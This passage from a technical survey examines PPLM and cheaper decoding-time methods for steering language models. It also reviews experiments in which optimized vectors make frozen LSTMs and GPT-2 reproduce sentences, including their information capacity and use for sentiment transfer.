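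People found text steered with gradients alone much less fluent than plain GPT-2's, but its perplexity was almost the same (41.8, against 42.1 for plain GPT-2). Scores from a separate sentiment classifier, trained on film reviews, broadly matched the annotators' judgments but showed smaller differences, ranging from 52.2% for plain GPT-2 to 78.8% for the full method. The classifier had to choose between positive and negative, so it would be right about half the time by chance, whereas the annotators could answer "neither".

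### Comparisons with other methods of control

Dathathri and colleagues also compared passages from the full method, in pairs, with passages from CTRL, weighted decoding, and the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had tuned by reinforcement learning.

| Rival | Task | PPLM | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Five topics | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| CTRL | Sentiment | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-2 tuned by reinforcement learning | Positive sentiment only | 84.4% | 13.3% |
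| Weighted decoding | Seven topics | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 61.1% | 18.9% |

PPLM roughly matched CTRL, a model nearly five times as large. The differences between them on topic and sentiment could be due to chance, because the comparison included only 100 topic passages and 30 sentiment passages from CTRL. CTRL's topic average also depends heavily on religion, where all 20 of its passages were on topic, compared with an average of 37.5% for the other four topics.

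The result for the tuned GPT-2 is hard to trust. Labelers in the original study had strongly preferred this model to the untuned one, and in the PPLM study the separate sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of its passages as positive. The PPLM paper gives the share that human raters judged positive as 13.3% in one place and 26.7% in another. The model's perplexity was 217, about five times that of plain GPT-2, so something had clearly gone wrong with its text. Openings as short as "The potato" may have been unlike the passages the model had learned to continue.

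PPLM also had an advantage in all of these comparisons because it could select from ten passages and the other methods could not. Without this reranking, its 46.9% on topics would still beat weighted decoding, but its 39.6% on sentiment would be far behind CTRL. The scores also depend on what the annotators saw alongside each passage. The full method scored 73.7% on sentiment when compared with its own weaker variants and 61.1% when compared with weighted decoding, so percentages from different pairings are only loosely comparable.

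### Toxic language

Dathathri and colleagues tested their toxicity classifier without reranking. Four volunteers labeled 50 passages per prompt as toxic or not, before and after steering. Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, which are nearly meaningless strings optimized to provoke racist text. PPLM cut the share of toxic passages on these prompts from 63.6% to 4.6%.

Steering worked much less well on three ordinary prompts, each just the name of an ethnic or religious group. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". None of these changes is statistically significant. Across the three prompts, 15 of 150 passages were toxic before steering and 10 of 150 after.

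The large effect on triggers may not come entirely from the classifier. These optimized strings probably depend on producing particular activations, so almost any edit to the cache might weaken them. A comparison with random edits of the same size would have distinguished between the two explanations, but Dathathri and colleagues don't report one.

### The cost of a gradient at every token

A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, so one PPLM update, which needs one of each, takes as much as three forward passes. Plain GPT-2 needs one forward pass per token. PPLM's three updates per token for topics add the equivalent of 9 more, and its ten updates per token for sentiment and toxicity add 30.

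A classifier adds computation to each update, because PPLM also has to run the expected embedding of the next token through GPT-2 and back. This doubles the 30 to about 60. But the rule of thumb assumes that the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights, which steering doesn't need. If a backward pass takes only as much computation as a forward pass, the total is about 40. Choosing the best of ten passages multiplies the computation by another ten, although a GPU can generate the ten in parallel.

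Measured times agree with this estimate. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, timed the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on passages of 256 tokens. It took 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 3.116 seconds with PPLM at ten updates, 52 times as long. A full passage therefore took about 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, found that a continuation of up to 20 tokens took 14 seconds with PPLM and 0.2 seconds without it, a factor of 70.

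The computation PPLM requires also limited how thoroughly other researchers could test it. Gehman and colleagues ran it on 10,000 of their 100,000 prompts, and *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ran it on 1,000 of 10,000.

### Cheaper methods that change the output probabilities

GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) went back to weighted decoding, which adjusts the probabilities of the candidate next tokens instead of the activations. Their scores come from trained models, so they can depend on the whole text and are not limited to a list of words.

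GeDi uses a small language model as a guide. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on labeled text with a control code in front, much as in CTRL. At each step they run this guide twice, once with the code for the wanted class $c$ and once with the code for its opposite. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into the probability that the text would belong to class $c$ after each candidate token, and this adjusts the large model's distribution:

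$$\tilde{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(c \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

An exponent $\omega$ above 1 strengthens the control. Suppose the text so far favors neither class, and the guide gives "delightful" a probability of 0.02 under the positive code and 0.005 under the negative one. The probability of the positive class after "delightful" is then 0.02/0.025 = 0.8. If "film" has a probability of 0.03 under both codes, its score is 0.5, so GeDi doesn't favor it, even though the guide was trained on film reviews and would generate text about films. Scoring the entire vocabulary takes two runs of the guide, whereas an ordinary classifier would need one run for every candidate token.

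FUDGE uses a small ordinary classifier and applies it only to the large model's 200 most probable next tokens. Given the text so far plus one candidate token, the classifier estimates the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein multiply this estimate by the large model's probability for the candidate. To train the classifier, they cut complete passages off at every point and label each fragment by whether the whole passage has the attribute.

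FUDGE can prepare for words that come later. In a passage about space, it wrote "a mysterious ship" before "Earth", although "ship" was not on the topic list. PPLM's word-list score depends only on the next token.

DExperts uses two fine-tuned language models, an expert trained on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. Liu and colleagues add the difference between their logits, $z^+$ and $z^-$, to the logits $z$ of the large model:

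$$\tilde{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

DExperts multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power $\alpha$, and then rescales. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is 1/4. At $\alpha = 2$, the setting for toxicity, DExperts divides the token's probability by 16 before rescaling.

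GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts are faster than PPLM because they run the large model forward once per token and never run it backward. On the same model, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token and PPLM took 3.116. Yang and Klein generated 420 passages of 80 tokens in 15 minutes with FUDGE and in "a few hours" with PPLM. The three methods also need only the large model's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues used DExperts on a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. PPLM could not have run through that interface because it needs the model's activations.

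These savings require more training beforehand. PPLM needs only a word list or a tiny classifier. GeDi needs a fine-tuned language model, DExperts normally needs two, and FUDGE's topic classifier was trained on ten million passages written by GPT-2. Fine-tuning can be quick, however. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 650 toxic comments in three minutes on one graphics processor, and these reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did.

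### What other researchers found

When Yang and Klein ran PPLM without reranking on the original seven topics and 20 openings, annotators judged 45% of its passages to be on topic, close to the original 46.9%. In the same comparison, FUDGE reached 74%, with slightly better fluency (4.16 against 4.05).

FUDGE reweights the output and still beat PPLM, which undercuts Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion that shifting the activations is more effective. They based that conclusion on the poor results of weighted decoding, an earlier method that also reweights the output. Yang and Klein also found that simple weighted decoding worked badly and often just repeated the listed words, but the problem seems to have been its crude scoring, not that it left the activations unchanged.

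PPLM's reported control over sentiment ranges from modest to almost none. Krause and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 continue the openings of book chapters, and annotators rated the sentiment of the results from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Plain GPT-2 scored 3.18. PPLM scored 3.53 when steered toward positive sentiment and 2.62 when steered toward negative, and its text still read like a book. The version of GeDi with the most book-like text scored 3.65 and 1.98.

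Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on openings from web text, scored the continuations with an automatic classifier, and found much less control. On openings that plain GPT-2 continued positively half the time, PPLM raised the positive share only to 53%, while DExperts raised it to 94%. On openings that plain GPT-2 always continued negatively, PPLM produced positive continuations 9% of the time and DExperts 36%. PPLM's average perplexity was 142 when steering towards positive text and 182 when steering towards negative text, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2. Liu and colleagues attribute the high averages to occasional passages with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that some of the text had broken down.

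The toxicity results conflict more sharply. Two studies sampled several continuations of openings from web text, scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and counted how often at least one continuation of a non-toxic opening was toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that PPLM reduced this rate from 48% to 17%, the lowest of any method they tested. Liu and colleagues found that PPLM barely changed it, from 52% for plain GPT-2 to 51.8%, while DExperts reduced it to about 12%.

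Part of the conflict arises because Gehman and colleagues, to save time, sampled 10 continuations per opening with PPLM and 25 with every other method. Fewer continuations mean fewer chances of a toxic one. Plain GPT-2's 48% chance of a toxic continuation in 25 would fall to 23% in 10 if every opening were equally risky, but could stay as high as 48% if the risk were concentrated in certain openings. PPLM's 17% is therefore still a reduction, but possibly a small one.

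After the same correction, PPLM no longer clearly outperforms further training on non-toxic text. Further training scored 23% with 25 continuations, which corresponds to between 10% and 23% with 10 continuations.

The remaining difference could come from the model or the classifier, because Liu and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 and had to retrain PPLM's toxicity classifier for it. Who ran the tests also matters, because Yang and Klein, Krause and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues were each presenting a competing method and had less reason to tune PPLM carefully than to tune their own. Gehman and colleagues, who reported PPLM's best toxicity result, were presenting a benchmark.

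PPLM failed most clearly at completing couplets, a task its inventors had not tried. Yang and Klein gave the models the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and asked for a second line that kept the meter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-2 21%, while PPLM and plain GPT-2 never succeeded. PPLM's classifiers, which take GPT-2's last layer as input, were very poor at recognizing meter and rhyme. FUDGE's classifiers take the text itself. Yang and Klein suspect that meter and rhyme are hard to extract from the last layer. If so, PPLM's gradient provides no useful direction for changing the text.

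## Can a single optimized vector make a frozen model reproduce a given sentence?

PPLM can steer GPT-2 only by following a classifier's gradient. When it fails, as it did with rhyme, the cause could be either the classifier or GPT-2. Sentence recovery uses no classifier. It searches for a vector that makes the frozen model reproduce a given sentence exactly. This isn't useful for producing new text, because the search requires the sentence in advance, but it tests what a frozen model can be made to write.

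### Recovering sentences from an LSTM

In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether a pretrained language model could serve as a general-purpose decoder. In translation, for example, an encoder would turn a German sentence into a vector, and a frozen English model would turn that vector into an English sentence. Such an encoder can work only if suitable vectors exist, so they searched for those vectors directly, without an encoder.

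Subramani and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs with 256, 512 or 1,024 units per layer on 50 million sentences of news, then froze them. An LSTM summarizes the text so far in a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token, instead of keeping a key-value cache. Each layer has two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, so the largest model's state has 2 × 2 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers.

To steer a model, they add a vector $z$ to its state before every update:

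$$h_{t-1} = f_\theta(h_{t-2} + z,\; x_{t-1})$$

Here $h$ is the state, $x_{t-1}$ is the latest token and $f_\theta$ is the LSTM's update with its weights $\theta$ fixed. The same $z$ enters at every step, so its influence doesn't fade as the sentence gets longer. The search looks for the vector that makes the target sentence most probable:

$$\hat{z} = \underset{z}{\text{argmax}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

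The sum is the log-probability of the whole sentence of $T$ tokens. If some $z$ gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the sentence has a probability of about 0.008. The gradient with respect to each correct token's logit is one minus that token's probability, so it is 0.99 for the third token and only 0.1 for each of the other two.

If the vector is smaller than the state, a fixed random matrix expands it to the state's size. If it is larger, the model treats it as several vectors and mixes them with attention at each step.

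Subramani and colleagues turned a vector back into text using beam search, which kept the five most probable partial sentences at each step. Keeping 10 or 20 made little difference. They didn't tell the model how long the sentence should be.

They tested 100 held-out news sentences, with ten random starting points for each. The largest model gave these results:

| Numbers in z | Exact match | BLEU |
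|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12.5% | 15.2 |
| 512 | 51.5% | 54.8 |
| 1,024 | 67.5% | 69.5 |
| 2,048 | 75.0% | 77.0 |
| 4,096 | 99.0% | 99.8 |
| 8,192 | 94.5% | 96.3 |
| 32,768 | 94.5% | 96.5 |

(The printed formula for exact match counts correct tokens. But the exact-match figures are lower than the share of each sentence that came out right before the first error, which is impossible for a count of tokens, so they must count whole sentences.)

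Subramani and colleagues define the effective dimension as the smallest size of $z$ that reaches a target level of recovery, or the best level available. For the largest model it is 4,096, the size of its state. They tested only powers of two, so a vector of 3,000 numbers might have worked as well. The middle model was at or near its peak at its state size of 2,048, with 87% exact matches. The smallest model, however, improved beyond its state size, from 64.5% of sentences recovered at 1,024 to 73% at 8,192.

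Once a model produced one wrong token, the tokens after it were almost never right. Most of the weaker combinations of model and vector size recovered almost nothing beyond 30 tokens.

The choice of optimizer seemed to matter a great deal. The successful runs used nonlinear conjugate gradient, which combines each new gradient with the previous direction and then searches for a good step length in the resulting direction. Adam, the standard optimizer for neural networks, never exceeded 1 BLEU. Subramani and colleagues took this as a sign of how irregular the search problem is, but they tried Adam only with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam rescales its steps so that each number in the vector moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At that rate, even 1,000 steps in a constant direction would move a number by only about 0.1, so the search may have stayed too close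 to its starting point.

### The same search on GPT-2

In 2022, Subramani and colleagues moved the experiment to the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 numbers at each position. They call the vector optimized for each sentence a steering vector.

1. It draws a random starting vector $z$.
2. GPT-2 processes the sentence with $z$ added to its activations at a chosen injection layer, either at the first position only or at every position. Each prediction is based on the true preceding tokens, so a single forward pass covers the whole sentence.
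3. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the sentence.
4. Backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in $z$.
5. The optimizer changes $z$ to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats up to 500 times.

In its simplest form, the update in step 5 is

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The published algorithm has a plus sign here, which would make the target sentence less probable with every step. The results could not have come from that rule, so the mistake must be in the printed version only.

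This time Adam worked, using a learning rate of 1 for most single layers, 10,000 times the rate that had failed on the LSTM. The model and injection method had also changed, so the higher rate may not be the only reason for the success, but the result shows that Adam can solve this kind of problem.

Subramani and colleagues drew 256 test sentences from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. They used eight length groups, spanning 5 to 128 words, and took eight sentences per group from each source. To test a vector, they gave GPT-2 only the vector and a start token, then decoded greedily until the model produced an end token or reached 1,024 tokens.

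Greedy decoding is a harder test than the search itself, because GPT-2 has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimized one vector per text at the input of Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. Given the true preceding tokens, the model predicted 99.96% of the 1,568 tokens in each text correctly. When it had to continue from its own output, average accuracy fell to 40%. In a related test, nearly all of the remaining errors were at the first two tokens, where a mistake disrupts everything after it. GPT-2's recovery scores already reflect any such errors.

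### Which layer the vector enters

When Subramani and colleagues added the vector at every position in a middle layer, recovery was perfect or nearly so. They numbered GPT-2's layers from 0 to 11 and tried two places in each, after the attention part and after the feedforward part. These are BLEU scores for a selection of layers:

| Layer | After attention | After feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.25 | 97.68 |
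| 1 | 98.06 | 99.54 |
| 3 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 6 | 100.00 | 99.62 |
| 7 | 99.62 | 100.00 |
| 9 | 99.22 | 98.61 |
| 10 | 97.50 | 95.24 |
| 11 | 86.04 | 6.29 |

A single failed sentence out of 256 would give a score of about 99.62, so the differences among the middle layers mean little. Recovery was poor only at the two ends. Adding the vector to the token embeddings, before layer 0, gave 33.99, and adding it just before the output head, the final matrix that produces the logits, gave 6.72. These two runs used a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 1, but the neighbouring places in the table scored almost the same with a rate of 1, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain the low scores.

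The failure at the output head follows from the arithmetic. If $W$ is the output head's matrix and $h_t$ the vector it multiplies, adding $z$ gives

$$W(h_t + z) = Wh_t + Wz$$

The extra term $Wz$ is the same at every position, so it gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty for the whole sentence, much as weighted decoding with a word list does. It can favour the words of the target sentence but can't put them in order. Suppose the target is "so long and thanks for all" and GPT-2 gives "so" a low probability as the first word. A bonus large enough to make "so" the most likely first word still applies at the next step, when "long" should be the most likely word.

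Adding the vector after the last feedforward network is almost the same as adding it at the output head, because only a normalization separates the two points. Adding it slightly earlier, after the last attention layer, raises the score from 6.29 to 86.04. The vector then passes through one feedforward network together with information about the text so far, so its effect can differ from one position to the next.

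The failure at the embeddings is harder to explain. Subramani and colleagues suspect that embeddings contain only low-level information about words, but the score jumps from 33.25 to 97.68 across a single feedforward part in layer 0, a large change for so little processing. Alternatively, a vector strong enough to control the output may obscure the differences between the tokens it is added to. If so, giving the vector its own position should help, because the word embeddings would stay intact.

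In an experiment on 64 sentences from books, Subramani and colleagues placed vectors in front of the text like extra tokens, as in soft prompts trained for whole tasks. One vector reached 81.7 BLEU, five reached 94.3, ten reached 98.7 and fifty reached 98.5. A single vector in a middle layer did better than the fifty, even though it contains 768 numbers and they contain 38,400, so a shortage of numbers can't explain their lower score.

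In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) repeated the experiment with one input vector and up to 3,000 optimization steps. The smallest GPT-2 reproduced 11 of 20 short pieces of a technical blog post, averaging 23 tokens, and none of 20 long pieces, averaging 213 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 40, as well as 20 Spanish texts. The input is therefore a poor place to control GPT-2, but this isn't true of every language model. Llama's vector is also longer, with 4,096 numbers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the vector's length.

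Each new text required a new search. For Llama 3.1 8B on a fast graphics processor, the search took an average of 147 steps (about 18 seconds) for 100 characters and 708 steps (about two minutes) for 1,000 characters.

Subramani and colleagues still got 99.80 BLEU on GPT-2 when they added the vector only at the first position, after the attention part of layer 6. There it changes the residual stream, and it can affect later positions only through the keys and values that layers 7 to 11 compute at the first position. In effect, this edits the key-value cache, as PPLM does. But PPLM recomputes its edit for every token, while this edit comes from 768 numbers and stays the same for the whole sentence.

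### Whether different searches find the same vector

The search starts from a random vector, so it could end somewhere different each time. Subramani and colleagues ran it from eight starting points for each of the 64 book sentences. For 63 sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence perfectly. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors for 20 of these sentences, each sentence's vectors formed their own tight cluster.

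Such plots can exaggerate clusters, because t-SNE, the method used to make them, is designed to keep near neighbours together and distorts larger distances. The average of the eight vectors for a sentence is better evidence, because it still reproduced the sentence with a BLEU score of 99.4. If the eight vectors had been in unrelated parts of the space, their average would probably have produced something else.

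Later experiments at the input of other models gave the opposite result. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimized several vectors for the same 64-token passage. Two vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Every straight line they examined between two vectors for the same passage included points that gave errors, so averaging two such vectors may not give one that reproduces the passage.

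Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used a related method and found that curved paths can connect solutions for the same text, and that points along these paths also reconstruct the text well. Tarasov and colleagues found that solutions for the same text were almost at right angles, even when the searches started at the same point and differed only in learning rate.

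These findings don't overturn the GPT-2 result, since the later studies placed the vectors at the input and mostly used longer texts. But they do show that the vectors that reproduce a given sentence need not all lie in one region. Whether they do seems to depend on the model, the injection layer or the optimizer, and these studies changed all three at once.

### How much information a vector can store

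Subramani and colleagues hypothesize that the information needed to generate a target sentence is "already encoded within the model". They therefore describe their method as "extracting" vectors, including in the paper's title. Perfect recovery fits this hypothesis, but also a much simpler account in which the optimizer encodes the sentence in the vector and GPT-2 decodes it.

The simpler account must be at least partly true. With fixed weights, a fixed start token and greedy decoding, GPT-2's output depends only on the vector, so two different sentences need two different vectors. The vector must therefore contain the information that distinguishes its sentence from all others. That information comes from optimizing the vector with the sentence as the target.

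The vector has plenty of room. At 16 bits per number, 768 numbers hold 12,288 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits to specify, so a sequence of 128 tokens takes about 2,000. Kuratov and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the number of tokens $L$ that one vector could specify:

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $b$ the bits per entry and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For GPT-2 the limit is 786 tokens, six times the length of the longest test sentences. As a file, the vector is even larger than the text. Subramani and colleagues put a 128-word sentence at 896 bytes and its vector at 1,536.

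Subramani and colleagues also tried shorter vectors, which a fixed random matrix expanded to 768 numbers. BLEU fell from 100 at 768 numbers to 93.93 at 576, 83.29 at 384 and 43.43 at 192. The short vectors still worked for short sentences but failed on longer ones, even though 192 numbers hold 3,072 bits, enough to list 196 arbitrary tokens. The limit on recovery must therefore be how much GPT-2 can decode from a vector, which is far less than the vector could hold in principle.

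The model also reduces how much information the vector has to hold. After "so long and thanks", for example, the vector hardly needs to specify "for". A token that GPT-2 gives a probability of 1/32 takes 5 bits to specify, because $-\log_2(1/32) = 5$. If that is typical, 128 tokens take 640 bits instead of 2,000. The hypothesis could therefore be true in a weaker sense, in which the model contains general knowledge of English and the vector supplies whatever that knowledge doesn't predict.

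### Tests with shuffled and random text

If a vector only encoded a list of tokens and didn't rely on the model's knowledge of language, it should work as well for nonsense as for English. The two recovery studies tested this.

In 2019, Subramani and colleagues generated 50 sequences by drawing each token at random from the vocabulary. The largest LSTM recovered many of the short ones, but recovery dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens. The same model had recovered nearly all the news sentences, and it did almost as well on transcripts of TED talks, which are very different from its training text.

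Subramani and colleagues tested GPT-2 on three sets of 64 sequences: sentences from books, the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and random tokens of matching lengths. They added the vectors after the attention part of layer 6. Recovery was best for the book sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random tokens. The gap between the random tokens and the other two sets was relatively large when the vector was added only at the first position. They concluded that the vectors use the language model rather than just storing the sequences.

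These controls rule out a plain list of tokens stored without using the model's predictions. They don't rule out storage altogether, because a storage method that uses a language model would produce the same ranking. For example, arithmetic coding encodes a text using about $-\log_2 p$ bits per token, where $p$ is the probability a language model gives that token. Nobody would call this steering the model. When Kuratov and colleagues tried it with Pythia-160M, which is about as large as the smallest GPT-2, it compressed passages from books by a factor of 6.8, but random words by only 2.8.

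The shuffled sentences also fit this account. They still contain many common words, which are easier to predict than tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, but they lack the word order that makes English predictable. They should therefore need more bits than the original sentences and fewer than random tokens. Recovery was likewise worse for shuffled sentences than for the originals, and worst for random tokens.

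A rough calculation for the LSTM suggests the same. Specifying a random token from its vocabulary of 20,234 takes 14.3 bits, so 25 random tokens take about 360. The model's perplexity on news was 48.9, or 5.6 bits per token, so 360 bits would specify about 64 tokens of news. If a vector could store only a few hundred usable bits, the model would begin to fail on random sequences at lengths where it could still easily reproduce ordinary sentences.

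### Measuring storage in bits

Kuratov and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how many bits a vector contributes. They first compute how many bits the frozen model needs to specify a text without the vector, $H_{LM}$, and then how many it needs with the vector in front. The difference is the information gain:

$$C_H = H_{LM} - H_{LM+\text{vector}}$$

For each model, they optimized one input vector per text for three kinds of text: published books, fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. They counted a text as recovered if the model got at least 99% of its tokens right, given the true preceding tokens. The table shows two of the models, one with vectors of 768 numbers and one with vectors of 4,096:

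| Model and text | Longest recovered text (tokens) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, books | 80 | 396 |
| Pythia-160M, fan fiction | 80 | 378 |
| Pythia-160M, random words | 65 | 501 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 792 | 4,541 |

Measured in tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recovers twice as much ordinary text as random text, the same kind of gap that the earlier controls had found. Measured in bits, the gap almost disappears. Each model has a roughly fixed budget. It reproduces a text if the text needs fewer bits than the budget, and for longer texts the vector saves about the same number of bits however long the text is. Random words use up the budget sooner because the model can't predict them. (Pythia-160M does even better in bits on random words than on books, which Kuratov and colleagues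 note as an exception to the general pattern.)

The fan fiction also rules out the most literal version of the original hypothesis, that the models already contain the sentences that vectors recover. These stories appeared after the models were released, yet vectors recovered them as easily as older books that were probably in the training data.

Only about 400 to 500 bits, or 3 to 4%, of the 12,288 bits in Pythia-160M's vector are usable. That capacity is close to the 640 bits estimated above for a long sentence in GPT-2, whose vectors are the same size. But the models differ, and a vector in a middle layer may hold more usable bits than one at the input.

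The number of bits a vector can contribute depends on the model as well as the vector's size. Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B have input vectors of 2,048 numbers and vocabularies of the same size, but on random words a vector gains 1,108 bits with Pythia and 1,852 with OLMo. General knowledge of English can't explain the difference, since it barely helps a model predict random words. Some models are evidently better at turning a vector into a sequence of tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues think the quality of pretraining is part of the reason.

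The LSTM results similarly hint that better-trained models may be easier to control with a vector. When Subramani and colleagues trained each model on 10 million sentences instead of 50 million, with the same architecture and vector size, the smallest model recovered 28.5% of sentences instead of 64.5%. The larger training set lowered bits per token by only about 9%, from 7.0 to 6.3, although a small saving can matter a lot for sentences near the limit.

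In ordinary recovery, each word of the text helps the model predict the next. Mezentsev and Oseledets instead filled the whole input with copies of two optimized vectors and had the frozen model predict every token at once, in a single forward pass, so everything specific to the text had to come from the two vectors. Llama-3.1-8B still produced up to 724 tokens of natural text with at least 99% accuracy, and 512 tokens of random text.

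They conclude from the lower figure for random text that the vectors represent something at a higher level rather than storing tokens directly. A count in bits again suggests otherwise. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the longest recovered random texts had fewer tokens than the longest passages from books but contained more information, about 1,550 bits compared with about 990.

The evidence suggests that the optimized vector stores what is specific to the sentence, while the frozen model supplies its knowledge of language and a way of turning the vector into words. The model acquired both in training for a different purpose. The phrase "already encoded within the model" fairly describes what the model contributes, but not the sentence itself.

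A vector that makes a model reproduce a text perfectly can still be useless for understanding it. Tarasov and colleagues placed such vectors in front of questions from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. Each vector made the model reproduce the passage exactly, and the passage itself remained in the input, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41% (guessing would give 25%). On another test, in which the model had to write out its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

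Tarasov and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to the vector, one group of layers at a time. Blocking it in the first several layers brought accuracy on HellaSwag back to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the passage. The early layers' use of the vector therefore both enables exact reproduction and disrupts the processing of ordinary text, which they call "brittle steering". The vectors that Subramani and colleagues found for GPT-2 may be less brittle, since distances between them partly track human judgments of sentence similarity, and simple arithmetic on them can turn a negative restaurant review into a positive one.

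## Can optimized sentence vectors be added and subtracted to change meaning?

The vectors found by sentence recovery could work like compressed files, each of which restores one text exactly. Averaging two compressed files produces garbage, and changing one word of a text can change most of the bytes in its compressed file. Subramani and colleagues (2022) tested whether their vectors have more structure by adding and subtracting them to try to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones, and the reverse.

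*Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can reconstruct texts perfectly without giving similar texts similar vectors. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a text into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into the text. Shen and colleagues trained one, called AAE, on 500 strings of zeros and ones that fell into five groups of similar strings. It reproduced every string perfectly, but the vectors of the five groups were mixed together, because any assignment of vectors to strings satisfies the training objective equally well. They then trained a second version, DAAE, to restore the original strings from corrupted copies, which gave similar strings similar vectors.

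The search for a steering vector includes no training to make vector arithmetic work. If arithmetic works anyway, the structure that allows it must come from GPT-2 or from how the search moves through GPT-2's activations.

### How to compute an offset vector

To make negative reviews positive, Subramani and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They optimize one vector for each of 100 negative and 100 positive sentences.
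2. They average the vectors of each class.
3. They subtract the negative average from the positive one, which gives the offset vector.
4. They optimize a vector for the new sentence, add a multiple $\lambda$ of the offset vector, and let GPT-2 decode the result.

In symbols, with a bar for an average over one class:

$$z_{\text{offset}} = \bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{source}}, \qquad \hat{z} = z_{\text{sentence}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{offset}}$$

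Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for sentiment and one for subject. Two positive sentences at (3, 2) and (5, −2) average to (4, 0), and two negative ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (0, 0), so the offset vector, which is the difference between the averages, is (4, 0). Adding $\lambda$ times this offset to a new negative sentence at (−1, 3), with $\lambda = 1$, moves it to (3, 3), which changes its sentiment but not its subject.

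Real vectors have 768 numbers, and there may not be one that represents only sentiment. Averaging 100 sentences also cancels out their subjects only approximately. If sentence vectors typically lie at a distance $\sigma$ from their class average, the noise left in the offset vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ independent sentences per class, which is 0.14$\sigma$ for 100 sentences per class and 0.45$\sigma$ for 10.

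Subramani and colleagues call the method unsupervised because they don't train a model on sentiment labels. The method still needs labels for the 200 sentences, and the user has to know the new sentence's sentiment to choose the direction.

### The Yelp test

The test sentences come from Yelp restaurant reviews that Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) prepared for *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*. They counted reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative, and gave every sentence the label of its review. They admit that this oversimplifies, since some sentences in a bad review are neutral. They also removed sentences longer than 15 words.

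For this test, Subramani and colleagues added the vectors after the attention part of layer 7, only at the first position. They measured accuracy as the share of edited sentences that a classifier trained on the Yelp data assigned to the target sentiment. They also measured how much of the original wording the edited sentences kept, using self-BLEU, the BLEU-4 score of the edited sentence against the original.

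A method that copied every sentence would have a self-BLEU of 100 and an accuracy close to zero, while one that always wrote "great food!" would have high accuracy but a low self-BLEU. Even an ideal edit lowers self-BLEU. Changing "the desserts were very bland." to "the desserts were very tasty." gives a score of only 54, counting the full stop as a word.

Subramani and colleagues tried ten values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 10, which trace out a curve from faithful copies towards stronger changes of sentiment. The figures that Shen and colleagues had published in 2019 for their autoencoders show the same trade-off, where $v$ is a sentiment vector computed from 100 sentences per class:

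| System | Accuracy | BLEU with original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, 1 × v | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| AAE, 1.5 × v | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
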